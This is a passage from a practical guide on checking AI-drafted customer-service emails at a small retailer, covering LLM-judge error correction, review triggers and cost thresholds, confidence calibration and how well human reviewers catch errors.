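In practice the shop has to estimate sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the judge flags 16 of the 20 wrong test drafts and passes 95 of the 100 right ones. Estimated sensitivity is 80% and estimated specificity is 95%, but with only 100 right drafts, the true specificity could easily be between 89% and 98%. If it is 98%, the formula gives an error rate of 7.7%. If it is 92%, the formula gives zero, and below that it gives a negative number.

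Lee and colleagues add up the uncertainty from all three estimates. If f is the flagged rate among n drafts, e the corrected error rate, s the sensitivity measured on a wrong drafts and t the specificity measured on b right ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[f(1 − f)/n + e² × s(1 − s)/a + (1 − e)² × t(1 − t)/b] ÷ (s + t − 1)²

For the retailer, about nine-tenths of this comes from the specificity term, because nearly all its drafts are right. With Lee and colleagues' adjustment for small samples, the 95% interval for the error rate is 0% to 9.3%, compared with 1.6% to 9.8% from reading 100 random drafts. Running the judge on 2,000 drafts therefore gave the retailer an estimate no more precise than the one it already had.

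Lee and colleagues also work out when using a judge gives a lower-variance estimate than a plain audit with the same number of human grades. By their condition, the retailer's judge does much worse, with about 2.4 times the variance of the audit. It would need a specificity of about 98% to match the audit. Judges do better when errors are common, so one with the same sensitivity and specificity would beat the audit for a system that is wrong 30% of the time. None of the seven current judges they tested met the condition on a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, but GPT-4.1 mini met it on an easier benchmark.

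The correction becomes more useful as grades accumulate. After a year of audits, the shop has about 48 wrong and 1,152 right drafts to test the judge on. The interval for a single month's error rate then runs from 1.8% to 6.5%, much narrower than the interval from that month's audit alone. The interval stays valid even if the error rate has risen, as long as the judge still flags the same share of wrong drafts and passes the same share of right ones.

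That condition could fail in several ways. The vendor can update the judge's model, which the shop can detect by having the judge regrade an anchor set, a fixed collection of graded outputs. A new drafting model may make subtler errors that the judge misses more often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying test results from one model to another without justification. Some of the 20 wrong test drafts contain errors that customers complained about, which may be easier to spot than the rest, so the real sensitivity could be below 80%.

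Comparing two prompts by their flagged rates is risky for the same reason. If a new prompt produces longer drafts and the judge is lenient with long drafts, the flagged rate falls even if the drafts are no better. Arawjo simulated comparisons with no real difference. In one case, judge and human grades had a kappa of 0.81, but tests on the uncorrected pass-or-fail grades still found a difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

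### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a judge's grades with human grades. The judge grades every draft, a person grades a random sample of them, and the shop uses the average difference between the two sets of grades on that sample to correct the judge's overall average. The shop doesn't need to estimate the judge's sensitivity or specificity separately, and its monthly audit already supplies the human grades.

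Suppose that in one month the audit finds 5 errors in 100 drafts. The judge flagged 10 of those 100, but only 150 of the other 1,900, or 7.9%. The audit sample therefore probably contains more errors than usual, and the estimate should come down a little. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a formula with an adjustable weight w on the judge, which can be rearranged as

estimate = error rate in the sample + w × (flagged rate in the other drafts − flagged rate in the sample)

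With a weight of 1, the estimate is 5% + 7.9% − 10%, or 2.9%. With a weight of 0.4, it is 4.2%. Neither weight biases the result in the long run, but they differ in precision. By the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the full-weight estimate has about 50% more variance than the audit alone. The best weight for this judge is a little below 0.4. The employee should estimate it from several months of earlier grades, since five errors are too few to set it reliably.

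How much work this saves depends on the correlation between the judge's grades and the person's, with each draft scored 1 if wrong and 0 if right. If N is the total number of outputs, n the number that people grade and r² the squared correlation, the human grades are worth

n ÷ (1 − r² × (1 − n/N))

grades without a judge. The retailer's r² is about 0.29, so its 100 grades are worth about 139. Put the other way, 72 grades with the judge give the precision of 100 without it, which saves 84 minutes a month. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) offers a similar rule of thumb: the number of human grades needed falls by roughly r².

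Arawjo recommends an r² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. The retailer's judge falls between the two. If maintaining it takes an hour a month, that uses up most of the 84 minutes. In real data, *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found only a marginal improvement from a standard version of the method when the model's preferences correlated weakly with people's.

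The best way to raise the retailer's r² is to cut false alarms. If the judge's specificity rose to 99% and its sensitivity stayed the same, it would wrongly flag about 19 drafts a month instead of 96, r² would rise to 0.6, and 100 grades would give as precise an estimate as about 230 grades without the judge. When the employee improves the prompt, she should read the false alarms first, but she should not use the test drafts for this work.

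Low volume reduces the benefit. A firm that grades 100 of its 200 monthly outputs gains only 17% at an r² of 0.29, because the judge can add grades for only the other 100. Small samples can also miss rare errors. Arawjo suggests at least 30 human grades, with an absolute minimum of 15, but if 4% of outputs contain errors, a sample of 30 will include no errors 29% of the time.

As in the ordinary audit, the graded drafts have to be a random sample and not mainly the flagged ones. But reading flagged drafts is a quick way to find errors to study. Reading all 160 takes eight hours and turns up 64 errors, or one every seven and a half minutes, compared with one every 75 minutes in a random sample.

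*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts model ratings in place of human ones only where the standard is clear and mistakes do little harm. An AI judge could therefore grade answers about return deadlines, but a person should grade the reply to a customer whose child was hurt by a product.

### Meta's judges for business agents

Meta's system checks conversations in which an AI agent answers a merchant's customers using the merchant's catalogue, prices and procedures. Luo and Gao's evidence comes from several such agents over two and a half years. The judges and a human reviewer assess each sampled conversation independently. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer decides after seeing both verdicts and the judges' reasons. Senior staff audit some of these decisions.

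Luo and Gao measure the judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is also the denominator of the correction formula. A value of 1 means perfect detection, and 0 means the verdicts carry no information. The retailer's judge scores 0.75. At detecting failures of the AI itself, Luo and Gao's whole system first scored −0.022, although the judges had been in use for over a year and every part had looked acceptable on its own. After three further audits, the score was 0.550, compared with 0.611 for human reviewers working with the judges. For failures caused by information the merchant had never supplied, the score rose from 0.299 to 0.686, and the comparable human score was 0.553.

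People and AI judges together were more accurate than either alone. When assessing whether one agent had completed the customer's task, the judges were right 75.6% of the time, people 67.9% and the combination 82.1%. For a second agent, the figures were 75.0%, 75.0% and 81.7%. Luo and Gao give no confidence intervals. They also changed the guidelines, judges and reviewer training during the same period, so it is impossible to tell which change helped. Most later readings showed little change.

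### Netflix's judges for recommendation texts

Netflix tested a feature that explains in a sentence why it recommends a title. The system produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, and three judges, one for each essential criterion, decided which could appear. A rejected explanation went back to the writing model with the judge's reason, for up to three more attempts. Over 75% eventually passed. The whole process cost a few thousand dollars a week.

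Kong and colleagues built the judges from about 900 explanations that people had graded, with a written reason for each grade. The graders marked 54% as failures. Failures were far rarer in ordinary output, but a balanced set shows more about how a judge handles them. During the test, at least three people rated each of about 300 explanations a week. The judges had to score no more than two standard deviations below the average rater, and they did every week.

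In a five-week trial with tens of millions of members, the explanations raised viewing of titles new to the member by 0.2% and sessions that led to a play by 0.3%. The comparison group saw no explanations, so the trial doesn't show what the judges contributed. The paper's figure of 98.6% agreement with people doesn't show this either, because it belongs to a separate model that only compared a judge's reason for rejecting a text with a person's reason.

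### What a small firm can copy

The retailer would need 45 hours a week to rate 300 texts three times each, at three minutes per rating, and it has six hours. It also can't run a trial that detects a change of 0.2%. The less demanding practices would still work well for the retailer. The employee can grade her monthly 100 drafts without seeing the judge's verdicts and then compare. She and the judge will disagree on about six drafts, which a second employee can settle in 20 minutes. For each disagreement, the two employees decide whether to correct the grade, the written definition or the judge's prompt.

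Like Meta, the shop can also distinguish cases where the AI misread the policy from cases where the policy file was missing or out of date. This takes one extra column, since the log already records which documents the system retrieved. The shop should also test the combined verdict from the four questions, because judges that each look fine individually can still be useless together.

The retailer can follow Netflix in recording a written reason for every failure and leaving a space for comments that fit no category. Netflix's raters kept finding explanations that passed all three criteria but still read oddly, and its experts revised the guidelines when such a pattern recurred. The prompts for the retailer's judge cover only four questions, so any other kind of error will first appear in the drafts that an employee reads herself.

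## Deciding which outputs a person must review

Fixed rules and an AI judge can flag a suspicious draft, but the draft still goes to the customer unless a review trigger holds it back. Researchers use the terms selective prediction and deferral for systems that act alone on some cases and pass the rest to a person. The retailer can't review everything, so it has to choose triggers that are worth an employee's time.

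### What a trigger can react to

Some drafts need human review, however likely they are to be right, because a mistake would be serious. Triggers for these drafts are based on whether they involve money, health, legal effect, or a step that the shop can't undo. Lonkar (2026) proposes five classes of error severity, from cosmetic to legally or safety critical, in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a theoretical framework for software that reads invoices and bank statements. The class depends on how the firm uses the information. A wrong date is a moderate problem in a search index but a critical one if it sets a filing deadline.

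Other triggers apply when there is reason to doubt a particular draft, such as a low confidence score, a failed check, or disagreement between several drafts of the same reply. Unfamiliar input needs its own triggers, because a model can give a high confidence score to a draft about a product it has no information on. Finally, a customer who asks for a person has often noticed a problem the software can't measure, such as a reply that missed the point, so an employee should write the answer herself instead of approving a draft.

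The retailer's full list has 11 triggers:

| What it reacts to | Trigger | Drafts a month |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The order is worth more than 100 euros, and the draft accepts or refuses a return, refund or replacement | 60 |
| Health | The email mentions an injury, an allergy, smoke or fire | 5 |
| Legal effect | The email mentions a lawyer, a consumer authority or a request for personal data | 10 |
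| Irreversibility | The draft confirms a cancellation, or contains an address that differs from the order record | 35 |
| Doubt | A price, date, policy figure, link or promise fails a fixed rule | 60 |
| Doubt | The AI judge fails the draft | 160 |
| Doubt | The confidence score is below 0.90 | 200 |
| Doubt | Three drafts of a reply about a return give different deadlines or amounts | 40 |
| Unfamiliar input | The email is not in English | 100 |
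| Unfamiliar input | The product is less than a month old, or the system found no policy document | 50 |
| Customer's request | The customer asks for a person, or has already written twice about the same problem | 30 |

The word searches will make mistakes. A search for "fire" also finds a question about a fire pit, which takes four minutes to review, and misses a customer who writes that a lamp "burned my hand". The list of search words for health should therefore be long, since reviewing five or even 20 drafts a month takes little time. The law requires human review for some uses, such as certain decisions about job applicants, even when no trigger flags the output.

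### The cost threshold

For the doubt triggers, the shop needs to know how doubtful a draft must be before a review pays for itself. Let q be the probability that a draft is correct. Sending it without review costs (1 − q) × 60 euros on average. If reviewers catch every error, reviewing it costs 3 euros. Review is cheaper when

3 < (1 − q) × 60

or, rearranged, when q is below 1 − 3/60, which is 95%. The general rule is:

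review if the probability of being correct < 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost)

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this is the only threshold that minimizes expected cost, as long as the probabilities are accurate. At the retailer, the average draft has a 96% chance of being right, just above the threshold, so reviewing all 2,000 drafts costs more than it saves.

Reviewers don't catch every error. If they catch 70%, reviewing a wrong draft saves an average of 0.70 × 60, or 42 euros. The threshold then falls to 1 − 3/42, or 92.9%, so review is worth paying for on fewer drafts. The 70% is an assumption until the shop has tested its reviewers.

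Lonkar gives another version, which subtracts the share of outputs that are wrong after review. If that share is 2%, the threshold is 1 − 0.02 − 0.05, or 93%. Unlike the catch rate, this share includes mistakes that reviewers introduce into correct drafts. But this version uses the same share for every draft, although reviewers will probably leave more errors in a bad batch than in a good one.

Both versions assume that the firm knows its costs. If an error actually costs 30 euros instead of 60, the threshold with perfect reviewers is 90%, not 95%. They also assume that every review takes the same time, that customers don't mind waiting, and that reviewers do equally well on easy and hard drafts. Biased scores also shift the threshold. If the scores are three points too high, a shop that sets its threshold at 95% is using 92%.

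### Why one error cost cannot serve all cases

The 60 euros is an average over errors with very different consequences. The table shows how far the threshold moves if reviewers catch 70% of errors:

| Error | Cost in euros | Review if the chance of being correct is below |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fabric for a cheap shirt | 10 | 57% |
| Average error | 60 | 92.9% |
| Wrongly accepted return of a 400-euro order | 400 | 98.9% |
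| Another customer's address | 5,000 | 99.9% |

With a single threshold of 92.9%, the shop would review a draft about fabric that is 90% likely to be right, spending 3 euros to save an average of 70 cents. It would also send out unreviewed a draft about the 400-euro order that is 97% likely to be right, although reviewing it would save an average of 8.40 euros.

The two highest thresholds are too strict for a small firm to apply through a confidence score. To show that an error rate is below 0.1%, the retailer would, by the rule of three, have to audit about 3,000 drafts without finding an error, which would take two and a half years. The stakes triggers therefore apply regardless of the score.

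A threshold can also work on average but fail on the rare cases that matter most. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, studied conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers and aims to include the right one in, say, 90% of cases. If the set contains exactly one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise a person decides. The method can reach 90% overall by including the right answer for 96% of common cases and under 1% of rare ones, such as frauds. Across 15 data sets, using a separate threshold for each class raised the share of rare cases whose set included the right answer by 61.7 percentage points on average. The study tested classifiers for tabular data, not language models, but the retailer could make the same mistake if it tuned one threshold on parcel questions and relied on it for emails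 about injuries.

### Where confidence scores come from

The draft that wrongly accepted the jacket's return had a confidence score of 0.93. A threshold of 95% would send it to review, and one of 92.9% would narrowly let it through. The difference only matters if drafts with a score of 0.93 are correct 93% of the time, which depends partly on where the score comes from.

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This costs almost nothing and works with any vendor. In *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 16 AI systems answered 750 questions about patient records and stated their confidence in each answer. Chatrath and colleagues measured how well the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is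 no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Their AUROC values ranged from 0.56 to 0.71 across the systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, which left few possible thresholds for human review.

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each candidate token. Some vendors make these token probabilities available. They are more useful for a one-word answer than for a whole email, where they partly reflect the choice of wording. The model might give similar probabilities to "Yes" and "Certainly" and a very high one to the wrong deadline. The retailer could instead use the probability the AI judge gives to "pass".

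With repeated sampling, the software requests several answers to the same question and counts how many match. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) uses the size of the largest group of matching answers as the confidence level. This works for deadlines and amounts, which software can compare. However, five answers cost five times as much as one, and all five can contain the same error, such as a wrong deadline taken from an outdated returns policy.

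A firm with enough graded outputs can also train a small, separate statistical model that combines several of these signals to estimate whether an output is right.

### Testing calibration with the audit sample

Calibration is the agreement between scores and actual accuracy. To test it, the employee sorts the graded drafts from her audits into bands by score and compares each band's average score with the share of its drafts that were right. The table covers a year of audits (1,200 drafts, 48 errors) during which the model and prompt did not change. The last column is the error rate multiplied by the 42 euros saved by reviewing a wrong draft.

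| Score | Drafts | Wrong | Average score | Share right (95% interval) | Saving per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 or more | 600 | 8 | 0.99 | 98.7% (97.4% to 99.3%) | 0.56 euros |
| 0.95 to 0.98 | 300 | 7 | 0.96 | 97.7% (95.3% to 98.9%) | 0.98 euros |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 180 | 15 | 0.93 | 91.7% (86.7% to 94.9%) | 3.50 euros |
| Below 0.90 | 120 | 18 | 0.82 | 85.0% (77.5% to 90.3%) | 6.30 euros |

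Reviewing a draft costs 3 euros. Review clearly saves more than that for scores below 0.90 and less for scores above 0.95. For scores between 0.90 and 0.95, the saving barely exceeds the cost, and the interval for the share of drafts that were right includes the 92.9% threshold, so it is uncertain whether review is worthwhile. The shop has set its trigger at 0.90. It could use the table in the same way even if the scores were badly calibrated, because the decision depends on the share of drafts in each score range that were right.

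The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between score and accuracy weighted by the number of drafts, is 1.1 percentage points. A useless score can also have a very low calibration error. If the system gave every draft 0.96, the scores would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the shop choose which drafts to review. The shop should therefore also check AUROC, which is about 0.76 for the bands in the table.

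Overall calibration can hide large errors in opposite directions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated that GPT-5-mini's behaviour implied an average accuracy of 80%, close to the actual 78%. In individual conditions, however, the estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. The retailer should at least check calibration separately for English and Dutch drafts. Lonkar adds that a firm has to test its scores on the unit it makes decisions about. A high score for each word does not make the whole reply likely to be right.

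Three audits turn up only about 12 errors, so the employee should use two bands instead of four. She must build the table from the random audit, because the drafts that reviewers see are not a representative sample.

### Letting the model decide for itself

A shop without confidence scores might instruct the model to pass an email to an employee when it is unsure. Models vary greatly in how often they do this. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to make yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Most prompts included a hint about how predictable the case was, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

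These choices were used to calculate each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half of its cases. The threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two other models it was above 100%, meaning that they would probably escalate more than half of their cases even if their predictions were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted its threshold.

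When the models did not get the hint, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used the escalation rate to infer the accuracy implied by each model's choices. This was higher than the actual accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%), so the models were mostly overconfident. The researchers did not ask the models for a confidence score.

They then told two models that "implementing a wrong answer costs 4× more than escalating", which makes 75% the best threshold. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating:

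| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs hardly helped Qwen unless it also reasoned before choosing. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate but led it to escalate too rarely. After training on worked examples, Qwen made the right choice in close to 100% of cases when the prompt contained the hint, but in only 48% to 68% of cases at this cost ratio without it.

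The retailer has no such hint for each email. The tasks were also simpler than answering customers, and newer models may do better. If the retailer does want the model to escalate, it should tell the model that an error costs 20 times as much as a review and allow it to reason. The retailer should then test the model on drafts that employees have already graded, counting how many wrong drafts and how many right ones it escalates. It is safer to have ordinary code compare a tested score with the threshold, since code applies the same threshold every time.

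### A separate predictor for content moderation

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a separate predictor for content moderation, the task of deciding whether posts break a platform's rules. The moderating model answered with a single digit, so its token probabilities applied directly to the decision. Besides yes and no, it could answer that the evidence was inconclusive or that the policy did not cover the case. The predictor combined the token probabilities, the model's stated confidence and flags for the last two answers.

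On a test of English texts, GPT-4o mini made 150 wrong decisions out of about 900, and trusting all of its decisions cost 127 dollars. With the best single measure, the gap between the two most probable answers, the system escalated 331 decisions and the reported cost was 132 dollars. With the combined predictor, it escalated 148 decisions and the reported cost was 38 dollars.

A firm would actually pay about 120 dollars, however, rather than 38. If 150 errors cost 127 dollars, each costs about 85 cents. A review costs 64% as much, or 54 cents, so 148 reviews cost 80 dollars. The published accuracy scores imply that about 100 of the 148 escalated decisions were wrong, which leaves 50 missed errors costing another 42 dollars. The total is hardly less than the 127 dollars the firm would pay with no review. The reported 38 dollars is lower because the formula also subtracts the cost of every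 error that review prevents. The combined predictor is still much better than the single measure, whose 331 reviews alone would cost about 180 dollars.

The saving is small because a review costs 64% as much as an error. Review is therefore worthwhile only for outputs with more than a 64% chance of being wrong, and about 68% of the escalated decisions were wrong, just above that threshold. At the retailer, where a review costs 5% as much as an error, an equally good predictor would save far more.

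But the retailer couldn't train a combined predictor soon, because it grades 1,200 drafts a year, of which only about 48 are wrong. Bachar and colleagues used about 3,500 labelled cases for the texts and 800 for a second test on videos. In the video test, the combined predictor was no better than the best single measure for three of nine models.

A shop can copy the two flags right away by having its AI judge say, whenever it answers "cannot tell", whether the order record is missing or the policy doesn't cover the case. An employee can look up a missing record, but a gap in the policy needs a new rule from the owner. Bachar and colleagues also found that having the model reason before answering inflated its confidence and worsened its calibration, so a shop that turns on reasoning to improve its model's escalation choices should retest the model's confidence scores.

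### When the triggers flag too many drafts

The retailer's employees can spend about 20 hours a month reviewing drafts, which is enough for 300. The 11 triggers go off 750 times a month, but many drafts set off several triggers. If 480 different drafts set off at least one, that is 180 more than the employees can review. They first review the 140 drafts that involve high stakes or a request for a person, which leaves time for 160 of the other 340.

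The obvious solution is to rank these by their risk of being wrong and review the riskiest. But some errors are harder to correct than others. Take two drafts whose errors would each cost 60 euros:

- Draft A says that a spare part fits a customer's old coffee machine. It has a 50% chance of being wrong, but the shop has little information on the machine, so a reviewer would catch the error only 20% of the time and would need ten minutes. The average saving is 0.50 × 0.20 × 60, or 6 euros, which is 60 cents a minute.
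- Draft B gives a return deadline. It has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a reviewer who compares it with the policy would catch 90% of such errors in two minutes. The average saving is 0.20 × 0.90 × 60, or 10.80 euros, which is 5.40 euros a minute.

Ranking by risk puts A first, although a minute spent reviewing B saves nine times as much. At wages of 75 cents a minute, reviewing A costs more than it saves.

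*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar calculation of review value, which multiplies risk by how easily someone can correct the error and by its impact, then divides by the review cost. The paper compares ranking by review value with ranking by risk, using 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half the answers were deliberately wrong, and only 144 could be reviewed. Almost all the answers selected by either ranking were wrong. Ranking by risk left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and ranking by review value left 60.0%, the lowest share possible. However, after the errors that the source data could settle were corrected, 88.1% of the wrong answers remained with ranking by risk and 71.6% with ranking by review value. When only 5% of answers were wrong, closer to the retailer's 4%, 63.2% and 55.1% of the wrong answers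 remained.

The gain came from choosing errors that were easy to correct. Ranking by review value found 93% of the altered numbers but none of the answers that overstated a claim's scope. It also raised the severity-weighted share of errors left unreviewed from 54.9% to 66.8%. Park and colleagues set the weights for ease of correction by hand, and raising them all by 0.2 removed the advantage. They also gave no credit for stopping an answer that nobody could correct. A shop employee who can't correct draft A can still stop it and tell the customer that she will ask the manufacturer. The retailer should count this as a catch, and rank by review value only after reserving review places for high-stakes answers.

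For the remaining 160 places, the shop can use rough groups instead of a score for each draft. Of the drafts that the AI judge fails, 40% are wrong, so reviewing one saves 0.40 × 42, or 16.80 euros. Drafts in Dutch are wrong 30% of the time, but if the judge works as well in Dutch as in English, it has already flagged most of the wrong ones. About six of the 72 or so Dutch drafts that it passes would then be wrong, so reviewing one would save only about 3.50 euros, compared with an average of 12.60 euros across all Dutch drafts. The shop should therefore estimate how many errors each trigger finds that the others miss.

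In the model by Saketos and colleagues, the best threshold falls as the review queue grows, because each case sent to a person delays the cases behind it. If delays in December add 3 euros to the cost of each review, the retailer's threshold drops from 92.9% to 1 − 6/42, or 85.7%.

### Judging the model and the reviewers together

Customers receive both reviewed and unreviewed replies, so the accuracy of the model alone doesn't show how reliable the service is. Chatrath and colleagues calculate the reliability of the whole arrangement as

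(share sent without review × its accuracy) + (share reviewed × its accuracy after review)

Suppose the retailer's 300 reviewed drafts include 66 of the 80 wrong ones, and reviewers catch 46 of them. The reviewed replies are 93.3% right and the other 1,700 are 99.2% right, for a combined 98.3%. The retailer sends 34 wrong replies instead of 80. Review costs 900 euros and prevents errors that would have cost 2,760 euros. If the retailer chose the 300 drafts at random, they would include only about 12 wrong ones, and review would cost the same but prevent only about 500 euros in losses.

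On the questions about patient records, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5% correctly. To show that the arrangement as a whole was at least 76% reliable, Chatrath and colleagues had to send 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers to review, but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.4. A firm that compared the two on accuracy alone would not see that GPT-5.4 required about a third more answers to be reviewed.

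These percentages assume that reviewers resolve 90% of the cases they receive, which nobody measured. The results would still hold if reviewers resolved 68% of Sonnet 5's cases, but they would need to resolve about 81% of GPT-5.4's. The amount of review at a single target can also be misleading. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the highest AUROC of all 16 systems but needed 61.9% of its cases reviewed, because its scores allowed no threshold closer to the target.

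Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. Only 46% of the arrangements passed on the new cases when they aimed for exactly the required reliability, but 95% passed when they aimed five points higher. The retailer should likewise aim somewhat above the reliability it needs, choose its threshold on one set of graded drafts, and test it on another.

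### Auditing the drafts that no trigger flags

Reviewers' corrections cover only the drafts that triggered a review, so they can't show how many errors went out in the rest. The monthly audit of 100 random drafts already includes about 85 that nobody reviewed, and the employee only has to count the errors in those separately. If 14 of the 1,700 unreviewed drafts are wrong, she will find fewer than one of them a month on average, so she needs about a year of audits for a useful estimate.

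Without such an audit, a mistaken decision to stop reviewing can last indefinitely. Saketos and colleagues describe how this happens in a system that learns only from the cases it sends to people. If a few lucky results make one confidence level look accurate, the system stops sending those cases and so gets no new evidence to correct its estimate. They solve this by assuming the lowest plausible accuracy, which keeps cases going to people until the evidence is strong enough.

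The retailer could face this problem after adding a Dutch policy file. If the true error rate has fallen only to 10%, there is still a 12% chance that the next 20 Dutch drafts will all be correct. By the rule of three, 20 correct drafts are consistent with an error rate of up to 15%, but review costs more than it saves only when the rate is below 7.1%. The retailer should therefore keep the trigger until it has seen 42 correct drafts in a row, which lowers the upper limit to 7.1%. After that, the random audit will still include about five Dutch drafts a month.

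When the employee finds a wrong draft that no trigger flagged, she may want to add a trigger for it. She should first run the new trigger on last month's log and count the drafts it flags, because each one would take the place of another draft in the 300.

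## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

The review triggers are useful only if the employees reading the flagged drafts notice which ones are wrong. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong drafts shown to her that she corrects or stops. The cost thresholds for the triggers are based on an assumed catch rate of 70%, but nobody at the shop has measured the actual rate.

Suppose the triggers hold back 300 drafts in a month, and these include 50 of the 80 wrong ones (fewer than the 66 in the earlier example). At a catch rate of 70%, reviewers stop 35 of them. The shop sends the 15 that reviewers miss and the 30 that no trigger flagged, so 45 of its 2,000 replies, or 2.25%, go out wrong. The table shows what happens if the triggers or the reviewers change:

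| Change | Wrong drafts reviewed | Caught | Sent | Share of replies that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 35 | 45 | 2.25% |
| Triggers find a fifth more errors | 60 | 42 | 38 | 1.9% |
| Catch rate rises by a fifth, to 84% | 50 | 42 | 38 | 1.9% |
| Catch rate falls to 30% | 50 | 15 | 65 | 3.25% |

The number of errors caught each month is 80 × the share that the triggers flag × the share of flagged errors that reviewers catch. Raising either share by a fifth has the same effect, but adding ten percentage points helps more if the share is the lower of the two. At the retailer, the triggers flag 62.5% of the errors and reviewers catch 70% of those. Raising the triggers' share by ten points would therefore lead to 5.6 more errors caught a month, compared with 5 from raising the reviewers' catch rate by ten points. If the catch rate were only 30%, the same improvement to the triggers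 would add only 2.4, and the shop should start with its reviewers.

At 30%, review also stops paying for itself. Reading 300 drafts costs 900 euros, and catching 15 errors saves 900 euros.

If reviewers also introduce a mistake into 2% of the 250 correct drafts in the queue, the shop sends 50 wrong replies instead of 45. Lonkar therefore recommends recording four outcomes: the reviewer corrects an error, accepts an error, needlessly changes a correct output, or passes an unclear case to someone else.

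### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. According to the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation. The review's clearest measurement comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

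People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. Researchers have known about this prevalence effect for two decades from studies of X-ray reading and airport baggage screening. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average. A majority vote among several students made the result slightly worse, because most of them were already wrong.

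Those were students looking at images, so the figure doesn't carry over to emails. But it does suggest a second benefit of good triggers, which is that reviewers see errors often enough to expect them. In the retailer's review queue, 17% of drafts are wrong, compared with 4% of all drafts. By contrast, *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that as an AI model improves, the remaining errors become rarer and easier to miss, so checking a very accurate system can cost more than checking a mediocre one.

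People also become less likely to detect a rare signal the longer they watch for it, according to the research summarized in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). The retailer's 300 drafts come to about 14 per working day, which take just under an hour to read. An employee who saved a week's drafts for Friday would have nearly five hours of reading.

Some errors are hard to find even for an alert reviewer with plenty of time. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI-drafted legal documents, separates errors in the text, such as an invented citation, from omissions. A reviewer can look up a citation, but nothing in the draft points to what is missing, so she has to redo the work to find it. At the retailer, an unanswered question is fairly easy to spot because the customer's email is on the screen. If a draft explains a return correctly but leaves out an exception for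 sale items, the omission is harder to spot unless the reviewer knows the exception.

### An experiment with 2,784 reviewers

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people check figures they believe an AI system has extracted. The 2,784 participants, recruited online in the United States, each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Beside each table was a figure "according to the AI", and participants judged whether it was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves, copying the kinds of error a language model made in earlier work. They measured performance on the last seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

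| Type of error | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented digits | 82% |
| Right table, wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Figure that breaks one of the task's rules | 31% |

Most participants missed the figure that broke a rule, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. How often participants wrongly corrected the output also varied by case. One correct suggestion looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

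Participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the others. They took about 55 seconds per table whether their judgement was right or wrong. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Sceptical participants caught more errors than those who liked AI, but they also rejected more correct figures.

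Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggested one. They rejected fewer suggestions, including fewer of the wrong ones. Because they also made fewer false corrections, their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others).

The retailer's employees know their own returns policy much better than these participants knew emissions accounting, so they might be better at catching misapplied rules. But more than half of the suggestions that counted were wrong, which should have given participants more reason to expect errors than reviewers have in a real queue. If the retailer's errors are mostly misapplied policies and its reviewers catch 31% of them, review barely covers its cost.

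### When people and AI do worse together

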